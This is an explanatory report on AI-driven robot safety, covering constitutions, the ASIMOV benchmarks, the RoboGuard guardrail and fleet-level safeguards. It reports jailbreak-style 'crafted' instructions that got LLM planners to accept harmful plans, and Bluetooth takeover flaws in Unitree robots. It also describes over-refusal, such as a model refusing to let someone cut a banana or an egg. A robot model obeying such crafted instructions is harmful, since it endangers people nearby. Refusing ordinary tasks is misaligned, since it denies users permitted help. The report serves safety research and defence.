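The process begins with a camera frame of an ordinary home or office, taken from a robot or a person's head. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then generates several contexts for the new picture. For each context, it writes good, neutral and bad instructions, along with rules that would forbid the bad ones. For a picture with a chainsaw, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any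 living being".

Thousands of rules made this way overlap and sometimes conflict. A merging step keeps a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. In an amending step, the model then imagines a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover that situation, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended law tells the robot to minimise harm. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the finished text before any robot uses it, which they can do because it is in plain English.

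The researchers tested 339 constitutions on the first ASIMOV benchmark, which asks whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene and compares the answer with human judgements. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% of the time with the one that did best overall. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the model's judgement, adding a constitution raised agreement from 33.6% to 80.9%. The comparison favours the constitutions somewhat, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question (whether an instruction was undesirable, rather than whether it broke a rule).

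That constitution has 128 rules and about 300,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review. Shorter ones can work well. On questions based on injury reports, a set of six rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%, while Asimov's three laws lowered it to 87.6%. These differences are small, though, because the injury questions have human labels for only 163 instructions, so five percentage points are about eight answers.

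### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

The second version of the benchmark tests whether a model can foresee an injury and act in time. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built it from American emergency department records. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity, and say whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

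ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 of these written scenarios and 287 short generated videos. In the videos, the model must also pick the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Another 164 images test whether the model respects the limits of a particular robot. For example, a developer tells the model that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kg, and the model must point only to objects within that limit.

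In September 2025, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, but the top score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. In the image test, models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The models scored highest at identifying injuries from text, which is the tested skill least like a robot's work, because a robot works from video and has to choose actions.

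Jindal and colleagues then trained models on examples that include reasoning about a robot's limits before the answer, and these models scored higher than all the others on the image test. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's robot models, which similarly reason about safety before acting.

Scores have risen substantially since then. Google published a comparison in July 2026, when it released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives the figures from Google's chart.

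| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

ER 1.6 was only about four months old at the time, and it did far worse than general-purpose models not specialised for robots. A model's safety score can evidently change by 50 points between versions, so a buyer needs results for the exact version in the robot. The chart also predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *LEASH* (2026), which proposes a safety layer for robots run by general-purpose models, reports that Astra's release drew new interest to such robots.

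Even 93% is low for a safety function. It means seven errors in every 100 test cases. Some of those may be false alarms, but the error rate is 700 times the one-in-10,000 miss rate that was already far too high for level d in the warehouse example. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which would seem to include a kitchen where a humanoid is carrying hot tea.

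Jindal and colleagues also removed scenarios from the benchmark when their human raters disagreed. This makes the scoring reliable but excludes some of the hardest cases, where people themselves are unsure what is safe. Google's own models generated the scenarios, images and videos, which may give Gemini an advantage.

Google's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a planning model that sends commands to a separate movement model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner must refuse tasks that break operating limits, and trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It must also avoid assigning tasks that the movement model probably can't do, and ask a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous. These decisions resemble what a deployed robot faces much more closely than multiple-choice questions about injuries do.

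### RoboGuard: from a general rule to a rejected plan

A check inside the planning model fails when the model's judgement fails. Researchers have repeatedly made such models, including ones that control commercial robots, accept harmful instructions. A separate check can still reject the resulting plan.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which combines a language model that interprets general rules with a conventional program that enforces them. The designer writes the rules and lists the robot's functions, such as "goto", which drives the robot to a named place. In the experiments, the rules required the robot to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

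As the robot works, it builds a map of places, objects and people. The language model turns the rules and the map into constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. The model does not receive the user's instruction, so a user cannot influence it directly.

Suppose the map shows an empty corridor (region 1) and a workshop where someone is lying under a car (region 2). From the rule against harming people, the model might derive this constraint:

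G ¬goto(region 2)

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never drive to region 2. RoboGuard joins the constraints from all the rules with "and" (∧):

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The conventional program converts φ_safe into a finite state machine and runs the proposed plan through it one action at a time. If the plan is to go to region 1 and then region 2, the machine is still in a permitted state after the first action but not the second, so RoboGuard rejects the plan.

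RoboGuard's published algorithm then passes a safe plan on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the safety constraint alone. In the example, the constraint would keep the robot out of the workshop but would not send it to the corridor. This is cruder than what Ravichandran and colleagues describe, which is that RoboGuard produces the safe plan closest to what the user wanted.

The researchers prove that the output always satisfies φ_safe, but not that φ_safe is the right constraint, which is where the failures in their tests arose. In some cases, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

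The tests of RoboGuard used a planner based on GPT-4o and covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. With ten wordings of each behaviour and three types of simulated surroundings, there were 210 trials per condition. The "crafted" instructions in the table are designed to overcome the planner's own refusals.

| Test | Unsafe plans, no check | Unsafe plans, with RoboGuard |
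|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful instructions, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Crafted instructions, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Crafted with full knowledge of RoboGuard, simulation | Not applicable | 5.2% |
| Plain harmful instructions, real robot | 0% | 0% |
| Crafted instructions, real robot | 100% | 0% |

The planner refused nearly all the plain instructions by itself, so RoboGuard made little difference. With the crafted instructions, RoboGuard blocked all but about five of 210 plans. Much of its success depends on the language model reasoning step by step before it writes a constraint. Without that reasoning, the share of unsafe plans in office tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

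### Tests on physical robots

For the real-world trials, Ravichandran and colleagues used a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner. They gave it 35 harmful instructions and 10 harmless ones. RoboGuard stopped every harmful plan and allowed every harmless task. It did slightly better than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to the harder scenes they could simulate.

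The two sets of results agree well, but the physical set is small. If we treat the 35 instructions as independent trials, a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 8% (at 95% confidence). Zero refusals on ten harmless tasks is compatible with a false refusal rate of up to 26%.

More recent work suggests that an LLM's refusal in conversation doesn't reliably predict its refusal when it controls a robot. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), on the risks of letting programming agents control robot arms, cites a 2026 paper with the claim "LLM refusal does not survive robot control" in its title. In the Jackal trials, by contrast, the planner refused every plain harmful instruction without help from RoboGuard. One possible reason is that the Jackal's planner chose among named actions, so the harm remained visible in the plan. An agent that writes code for an arm may break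 the same task into small movements, none of which looks dangerous.

Tests on real hardware are still scarce. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, lists RoboHarm as a benchmark for refusal on real robot arms, but found no test on a physical robot that measures the full time between a danger appearing and the robot responding. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear, but they don't give the number of trials or the failure rate. It is therefore unknown how much of the model's 93% carries over to a moving robot.

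A good plan can still fail when the robot carries it out. In Google's tests of how well ER 2 directs other systems through a task, it scored 74.0% when a person operated the robot remotely and 60.0% when a movement model did, according to Utomo. These scores measure task performance, not safety, but a movement model that can fail to carry out an ordinary instruction can also fail to carry out a safety instruction such as "keep the blade pointed away from her".

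### Missing context

A check can only use the facts it receives. In one Jackal trial, the instruction was to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraint and the robot began to explore. When the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and kept the robot away from them. This worked because a camera could detect the missing fact, which was the person's presence.

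Checking whether a robot is about to give someone the wrong medicine is harder, because a camera can read the label on a box but can't show the patient's prescription, their allergies or the dose they took an hour ago. The obvious remedy is to ask a person, and ASIMOV-Agentic rightly tests for this, but the model first has to detect that it lacks the information.

Some dangers also build up over several harmless steps. Moving a chair to the kitchen counter and leaving pills on the top shelf are each harmless, but together they give a toddler a way to reach the pills. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the same problem in conversation, where replies that are acceptable one by one can drift into something harmful. The researchers use a second model to follow the whole interaction and correct its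 course, and have applied this method to autism therapy at home and to calming pupils in schools. A robot could use the same method to judge an instruction in light of what it has already done.

### Refusing harmless requests

Sermanet and colleagues tested a model with a constitution over live video calls, asking it about objects on a table. It correctly allowed a knife to be used on a banana and objected when a hand was on the board instead. Another time, it refused to allow cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, on the ground that an egg is a living thing. The researchers don't count this objection as an error, since people disagree about it, but a family trying to cook the egg probably would.

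A check can easily refuse more harmless instructions than dangerous ones, because dangerous instructions are rare. Suppose one instruction in 10,000 is dangerous and the check wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones. It would refuse about 200 harmless instructions for every dangerous one it caught. People would soon learn to rephrase instructions until the robot agreed, or would switch the check off.

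Refusing can also cause harm directly, as when a robot won't bring an inhaler because a rule forbids it to handle medicines. Ramnauth and colleagues call excessive refusal a persistent failure of safety training. Instead of blocking a response, their second model can request a new one or redirect the conversation. Similarly, a robot could hand over a knife handle first, which is more useful than refusing and just as safe.

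### Slow answers

A check that runs once before the robot moves can take a few seconds without much harm. RoboGuard queries its language model once, using about 4,300 tokens (word fragments). More checks or longer rules increase the delay. Sermanet and colleagues found a 32-rule constitution that averaged 82.3% across normal and corrupted models, two points below the best constitution, which was 24 times as long.

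The speed of the check matters far more once the robot is moving, because an approved plan can become dangerous before it ends. A robot may get permission to carry boiling water across an empty kitchen, and then a child runs in. Google's streaming service for ER 2 accepts at most one image per second, according to Utomo, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers at least 1.6 metres between images. When ER 2 identifies the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average, and a cup can overflow in that time.

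Smaller models that run on the robot respond faster but tend to judge less accurately. In the 2025 tests by Jindal and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at recognising the type of injury. A plan check therefore can't replace the scanner and safety controller, which react in a fraction of a second. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* likewise says that the company's models' ability to stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

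### Sharing the planner's mistakes

A separate safety program can still make the same errors as the planner it checks. Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o both for the planner and for the model that writes RoboGuard's constraints, and both relied on the same map. If the mapping software labels a bottle of drain cleaner as water, the planner will plan to serve it to a thirsty guest and RoboGuard won't flag the plan. The researchers acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly corrupted one would cause safety failures.

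*LEASH* has a similar weakness. It places three gates around the planner, but the planner and gates all use the same safety policy. This keeps them from contradicting each other, but a danger the policy omits can pass through every gate.

Sermanet and colleagues propose a physically separate "safety brain" that inspects every command sent to the robot's body. They tested only the central idea, by having a second model check seven dangerous driving commands, such as ignoring a red light. In its simplest form, without a constitution, the second model caught five of the seven, and with the best prompts and rules it caught all seven. But the test included no safe commands, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

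Using a different language model for the check would remove some shared errors, but both models could still misread the same blurred label. Information from another source is more valuable. For medicines, a robot could scan the barcode on the box and have an ordinary program compare it with the patient's prescription. The program couldn't check for dangers involving stoves or knives, but it would catch the wrong box even if both language models had misidentified it.

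## Protecting a whole fleet

A robot that mistakes drain cleaner for water because the label is smudged puts one household at risk, but if a software error causes the mistake, every robot with that software can repeat it. In the earlier example of 38,000 humanoids, hardware faults disabled a level d safety function in 8 to 76 robots a year. A faulty update could disable it in all 38,000 on one day, so engineers calculate shared failures separately from independent ones.

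Shared software also means that one repair can fix every robot. Fleet safeguards are meant to let these repairs through while blocking faults and intruders.

Most of the evidence comes from driverless taxis, because companies already run them in fleets of thousands and American regulators publish records of what goes wrong. They are easier to manage than humanoids, since a car doesn't fall over when it stops and the operator often owns the whole fleet.

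### Signed software and the Unitree vulnerability

Signed software carries a code that only the holder of the manufacturer's secret key can produce. The robot checks this code before it installs an update. Secure start-up repeats the check whenever someone switches the robot on, and the robot refuses to run software that fails.

A valid signature proves who released the software, but not that the software is safe. Someone who steals the signing key can sign anything, and an intruder who takes over a running program may not need to change the stored software. The check can also block good software. If a certificate behind the signature expires, a whole fleet may fail to start at once.

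On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a vulnerability in Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby on its own. Makris warned that an attacker could also block software updates, including any fix from the manufacturer. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, though even that could make a standing humanoid fall.

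They first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them "in the near future". Owners were still waiting for the repair about four months or more after the first warning.

Unitree also said that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user allows it, according to Pandaily. Staying offline helps protect a robot from attacks over the internet but not from an attacker nearby, and the robot may never receive the repair. In August 2026, another researcher disclosed two more flaws that give an attacker full control of the G1 EDU. No software version had been confirmed to fix either flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

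Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and put the robot on an isolated network. That is good advice for a laboratory, but few families will follow it, and isolation can cut the robot off from updates and remote help. Researchers have paid less attention to these problems than to collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety.

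### Updating a few robots first

Manufacturers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few robots first. If falls, collisions or emergency stops rise above their usual rate, the system automatically restores the previous version. Otherwise, the update goes to the rest of the fleet.

The first group of robots to receive an update has to run long enough for a rare flaw to appear. If a flaw causes r incidents per robot-hour, the chance of at least one incident among N updated robots within t hours is 1 − e^(−rNt). The illustrative figures below assume a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work ten hours a day, and a flaw that causes one incident per 10,000 robot-hours.

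| Robots with the update | Days in use | Incidents expected | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A one-day trial with 100 robots would probably miss a flaw that would cause ten incidents a day in the full fleet. The calculation also holds only if the first robots work in the same conditions as the rest. Even a long warehouse trial won't reveal a flaw that appears only around toddlers.

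In 2025, a flaw of this kind reached the whole fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to an update that most cars received in mid-September.

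The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so some cars classified themselves as being in the school bus's way. Engineers could have tested the feature and the new predictions separately without finding the problem, because it arose only when the two worked together beside a school bus.

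Health monitoring can catch faults that get past the first group. Robots send the manufacturer data such as motor temperatures, falls and sudden stops, and an unusual value or trend raises an alert. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known school bus case on 22 September, three days before police issued the first related citation. But its engineers didn't identify the cause until October, after such cases had become more frequent.

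Monitoring requires a connection and the owner's trust. IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches found Unitree robots were sending data, potentially including sound and images, to servers in China without disclosure. Unitree says that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. An owner who doesn't believe this may disconnect the robot, which also ends the monitoring.

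When an update repairs a safety flaw, staged release leaves some robots with the flaw until the rollout ends. Waymo took 12 days, from 5 to 17 November, to install the school bus fix across its fleet, and the last related citation dates from 14 November. Automatic reversal can also bring back a dangerous flaw that the update had removed.

### When every robot asks for help at once

A robot that can't determine what to do can stop and request help from a person. Waymo's remote assistance agents respond to requests from its cars, but the cars still drive themselves. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. A ratio like that works as long as the cars need help at different times.

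On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

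More than 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), a city transport agency's account of a later hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo, and city officials said one response took almost an hour.

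Such a system overloads quickly. For example, if 1,500 cars ask for help at the same moment and each question takes an agent two minutes, 70 agents need 43 minutes to reach the last car.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). That is mostly right, since each car was probably following its rules, but the rule for requesting confirmation was unsuitable for a large fleet. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, when a power cut would have produced far fewer of them.

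Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, notes that agents may have to free the cars in a particular order to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes some human checks. It would be safer to also start clearing the roads automatically once the queue for help passes a set length.

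Agents also make mistakes when they aren't busy. On 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo installed its school bus fix, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

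Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven operators, and all of them claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office notes that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim. A car can reject advice that contradicts its sensor data, but it usually requests advice because that data is ambiguous.

### Stopping a fleet from a distance

A remote stop lets an employee or a monitoring program halt every connected robot with one command. It is most useful when each minute of delay adds to the danger, such as when an attacker is taking control of one robot after another. But a command that reaches the whole fleet can also harm people near any of the robots.

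On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system failure", according to GDN Online. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles running into the back of some stopped cars, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. There is no public evidence that anyone sent a stop command, but a badly timed one would have had much the same effect.

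Walking robots would do worse if halted suddenly. In Sun and colleagues' simulations of one task, a sudden halt caused a fall or collision 28% of the time. At that rate, halting a fleet of 10,000 would cause 2,800 falls or collisions. If one in a hundred of those hurt somebody, there would be 28 injuries.

Suppose each robot instead took ten minutes to put down what it was carrying, move out of the way and sit. The fleet would run for another 1,667 robot-hours. If sitting down hurt nobody, the sudden halt would be better only for a flaw that injured someone more than once every 60 robot-hours. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that an orderly stop should be the default. Operators should keep the sudden halt for extreme cases such as an attack.

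A remote stop command can't reach a robot that is offline. If 2% of a 10,000-robot fleet were offline in lifts, basements or homes with broken routers, 200 robots would keep running. Engineers can instead design each robot to stop when it no longer receives a regular signal. Jamming the connection then can't prevent a stop, but a network failure halts every robot in the area.

The San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so losing contact with a fleet is a realistic danger. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. A reasonable compromise is for a robot that loses contact to finish or safely abandon its current action, move out of the way and accept no new tasks until it reconnects. A stop button on the robot or a hand-held pendant, like the one Koetsier describes for Agility's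 Digit, lets people nearby stop it without going through the manufacturer's servers.

Anyone who gains control of the remote stop can halt the fleet, and they can do far more harm if the same channel can also steer or reprogram robots. Pandaily reports that hackers obtained the management keys to a cloud service for Unitree's discontinued Go1 robot dog and gained control through it. The remote stop should therefore have its own key and only be able to stop robots. Requiring two employees to approve a fleet-wide command would protect against a stolen password or a disgruntled employee, but it would also delay a justified stop.

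Somebody then has to move the stopped machines. Some of Waymo's American staff can make a stopped car move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A 129-kilogram Digit stopped in a fire exit would be a similar problem, and most people couldn't drag it away alone.

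Often the operator can ban one dangerous activity and leave the robots running. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The maker of a home robot could likewise block it from carrying hot liquids until a repair was ready, while still letting it fold laundry.

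### Event recorders and incident reports

An event recorder saves sensor data, commands and software versions from the moments before and after a collision, fall or emergency stop. It helps investigators tell a faulty part from a bad command. After the Xiangyang kick, for example, a complete log should have shown which command the operator sent.

A recorder can lose its data in a power failure or overwrite it before anyone asks for it. It may not start if the robot doesn't detect the impact, which is most likely when the sensors have failed. If only the manufacturer can read the data, injured people depend on the company they may want to sue. China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids on 2 December 2026, including one on data recording. According to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, the draft ethics standard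 would also give each robot a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible.

Incident reports let a regulator compare accidents that seem isolated to their victims. In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report serious crashes on public roads within five days if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if they meet certain conditions, such as property damage above $1,000. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

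The order covers only vehicles made mainly for public roads, so it does not cover a humanoid robot in a shop or kitchen. More general rules apply to other robots.

| Robot | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi on a public road | Manufacturer or operator | A crash with a death, hospital treatment, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, an opened airbag or a towed vehicle | 5 days |
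| Robot at work | Employer | A worker's death | 8 hours |
| Robot at work | Employer | A worker's amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission | 24 hours |
| Household robot | Manufacturer, importer or seller | Information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours |

Other robots have shorter reporting deadlines, but their reporting rules exclude more incidents. A robotaxi company must report hitting a pedestrian even if the car was not at fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator that day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). If a household robot knocked over a child in similar circumstances, its maker could decide that the robot had no defect and that there was nothing to report.

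NHTSA had the same difficulty with cars. According to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its older rules required manufacturers to report deaths and injuries only when somebody alleged a defect, and the quarterly reports did not identify automated vehicles. The agency concluded that these reports were too late and too incomplete to reveal defects in automated driving. The same argument applies to household robots and is a strong case for requiring a report whenever an injury occurs.

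The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a car that blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, because its staff often didn't follow up for several days. The order expires in April 2028 unless the agency renews it.

### Recalling software

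A recall begins when a manufacturer or regulator decides that a product has a safety defect. For software, the repair is usually an update, and the manufacturer may finish it before announcing the recall. In the school bus case, Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release a fix, finished installing it on all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November, and decided to issue a recall on 2 December. Waymo completed the repair 18 days after deciding to release the fix and 56 days after the first known case.

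That is fast for a fleet of this size, but the repair may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Both can be true if later improvements worked, or if some cars passed buses without being cited. The wrong answer in Austin also shows that cars can repeat the same dangerous behaviour for a different reason, which the original update could not have fixed.

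A freeway problem also returned after a recall. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that might enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). No collisions or injuries resulted, but California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The resulting recall of 4,488 cars had no permanent repair by the end of November. A regulator therefore needs evidence that the dangerous behaviour has stopped, not just a record that every car has the update.

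Quick repairs can also delay public warnings. Avride, another robotaxi company, used software updates between January and March 2026 to fix a problem with its cars' sideways manoeuvres, but decided to report it only on 13 August, according to a filing with NHTSA (2026). The company was right to fix the cars first, but other developers might have looked for the same flaw in their own software if they had known about it in March.

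Robots sold to the public will be harder to recall than Waymo's cars. Waymo owns all its affected cars, so it can check their software and doesn't need to contact any owners. A humanoid may be switched off, permanently offline or with its third owner. Its manufacturer could program it to stop working until it has installed a safety update, but someone who relies on the robot to get out of bed could then be left without help.

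## Whether one safeguard is enough

There are two reasons to give a robot more than one safeguard. Any safeguard may fail when it is needed, and each covers only some of the ways a robot can hurt people. Since the 1990s, engineers in the chemical industry have handled the first problem with layers of protection analysis, which multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails. The result depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail for separate reasons.

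### Multiplying the chances of failure

The analysis takes one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a person stepping into a robot's path and the robot hitting them. It estimates how often the accident will happen:

f_accident = f_danger × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Here f_danger is how often the dangerous situation arises, and each P is one layer's probability of failure on demand. If the result is too high, engineers can add a layer, improve an existing one or make the dangerous situation rarer. A safeguard that has no effect on a given accident has a P of 1 for that accident. Padding on a robot's arm, for example, doesn't protect a patient who gets the wrong medicine.

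Suppose that a million robots each meet one dangerous situation a year and that each safety layer fails once in 100 times. One layer would leave 10,000 accidents a year. Adding a second would reduce that to 100 if the layers fail independently, meaning that when one fails, the other is no more likely to fail.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both layers, such as a blocked camera they share. The shared cause lets through 1,000 accidents (0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000). Each layer also fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time, and these separate failures coincide in another 81 cases (0.009 × 0.009 × 1,000,000).

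| Layers | Accidents a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| One | 10,000 |
| Two, independent | 100 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 1,081 |
| Three, all with the same shared cause | 1,001 |
| Three, the third with unrelated causes | 11 |

A third layer that uses the same camera prevents 80 accidents a year, while one that fails for unrelated reasons prevents 1,070. Halving the shared failures of the first two layers would prevent about 490 without a third layer.

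Aircraft designers have failed to anticipate that one cause could disable several redundant parts at once. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a cockpit indication of one as an instrument fault.

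Downer also points out that multiplying failure rates lets engineers claim far more reliability than they have tested. If a safeguard passes 300 tests in a row, it probably fails less than once in 100 times (at 95% confidence). Testing two safeguards this way takes 600 tests, and multiplying their failure rates gives a combined rate below one in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing the pair together would take about 30,000 tests. Engineers who multiply replace the other 29,400 tests with the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify that assumption for very reliable software.

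### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical copies of a program share every bug. Supporters of N-version programming hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and putting the outputs to a vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 trial inputs. The researchers then ran them on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

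On average, the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. But they failed together much more often than they would have by chance, so the researchers rejected the assumption that their failures were independent.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.00015% (3 × 0.0007²), about 27 times lower than the observed rate.

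Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, blamed the faults on a casual programming process and said a rigorous one would have removed most of them. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. Its results, like theirs, were inconsistent with the programs failing independently.

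That shows whether failures were independent, but not how much shared failures raise the failure rate. In the NASA study, single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs and groups of three on 0.02%. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed on about 0.01%, so shared failures only doubled the rate. An engineer who knows only that two safeguards are not fully independent can't tell whether to expect twice the predicted failures or 27 times as many.

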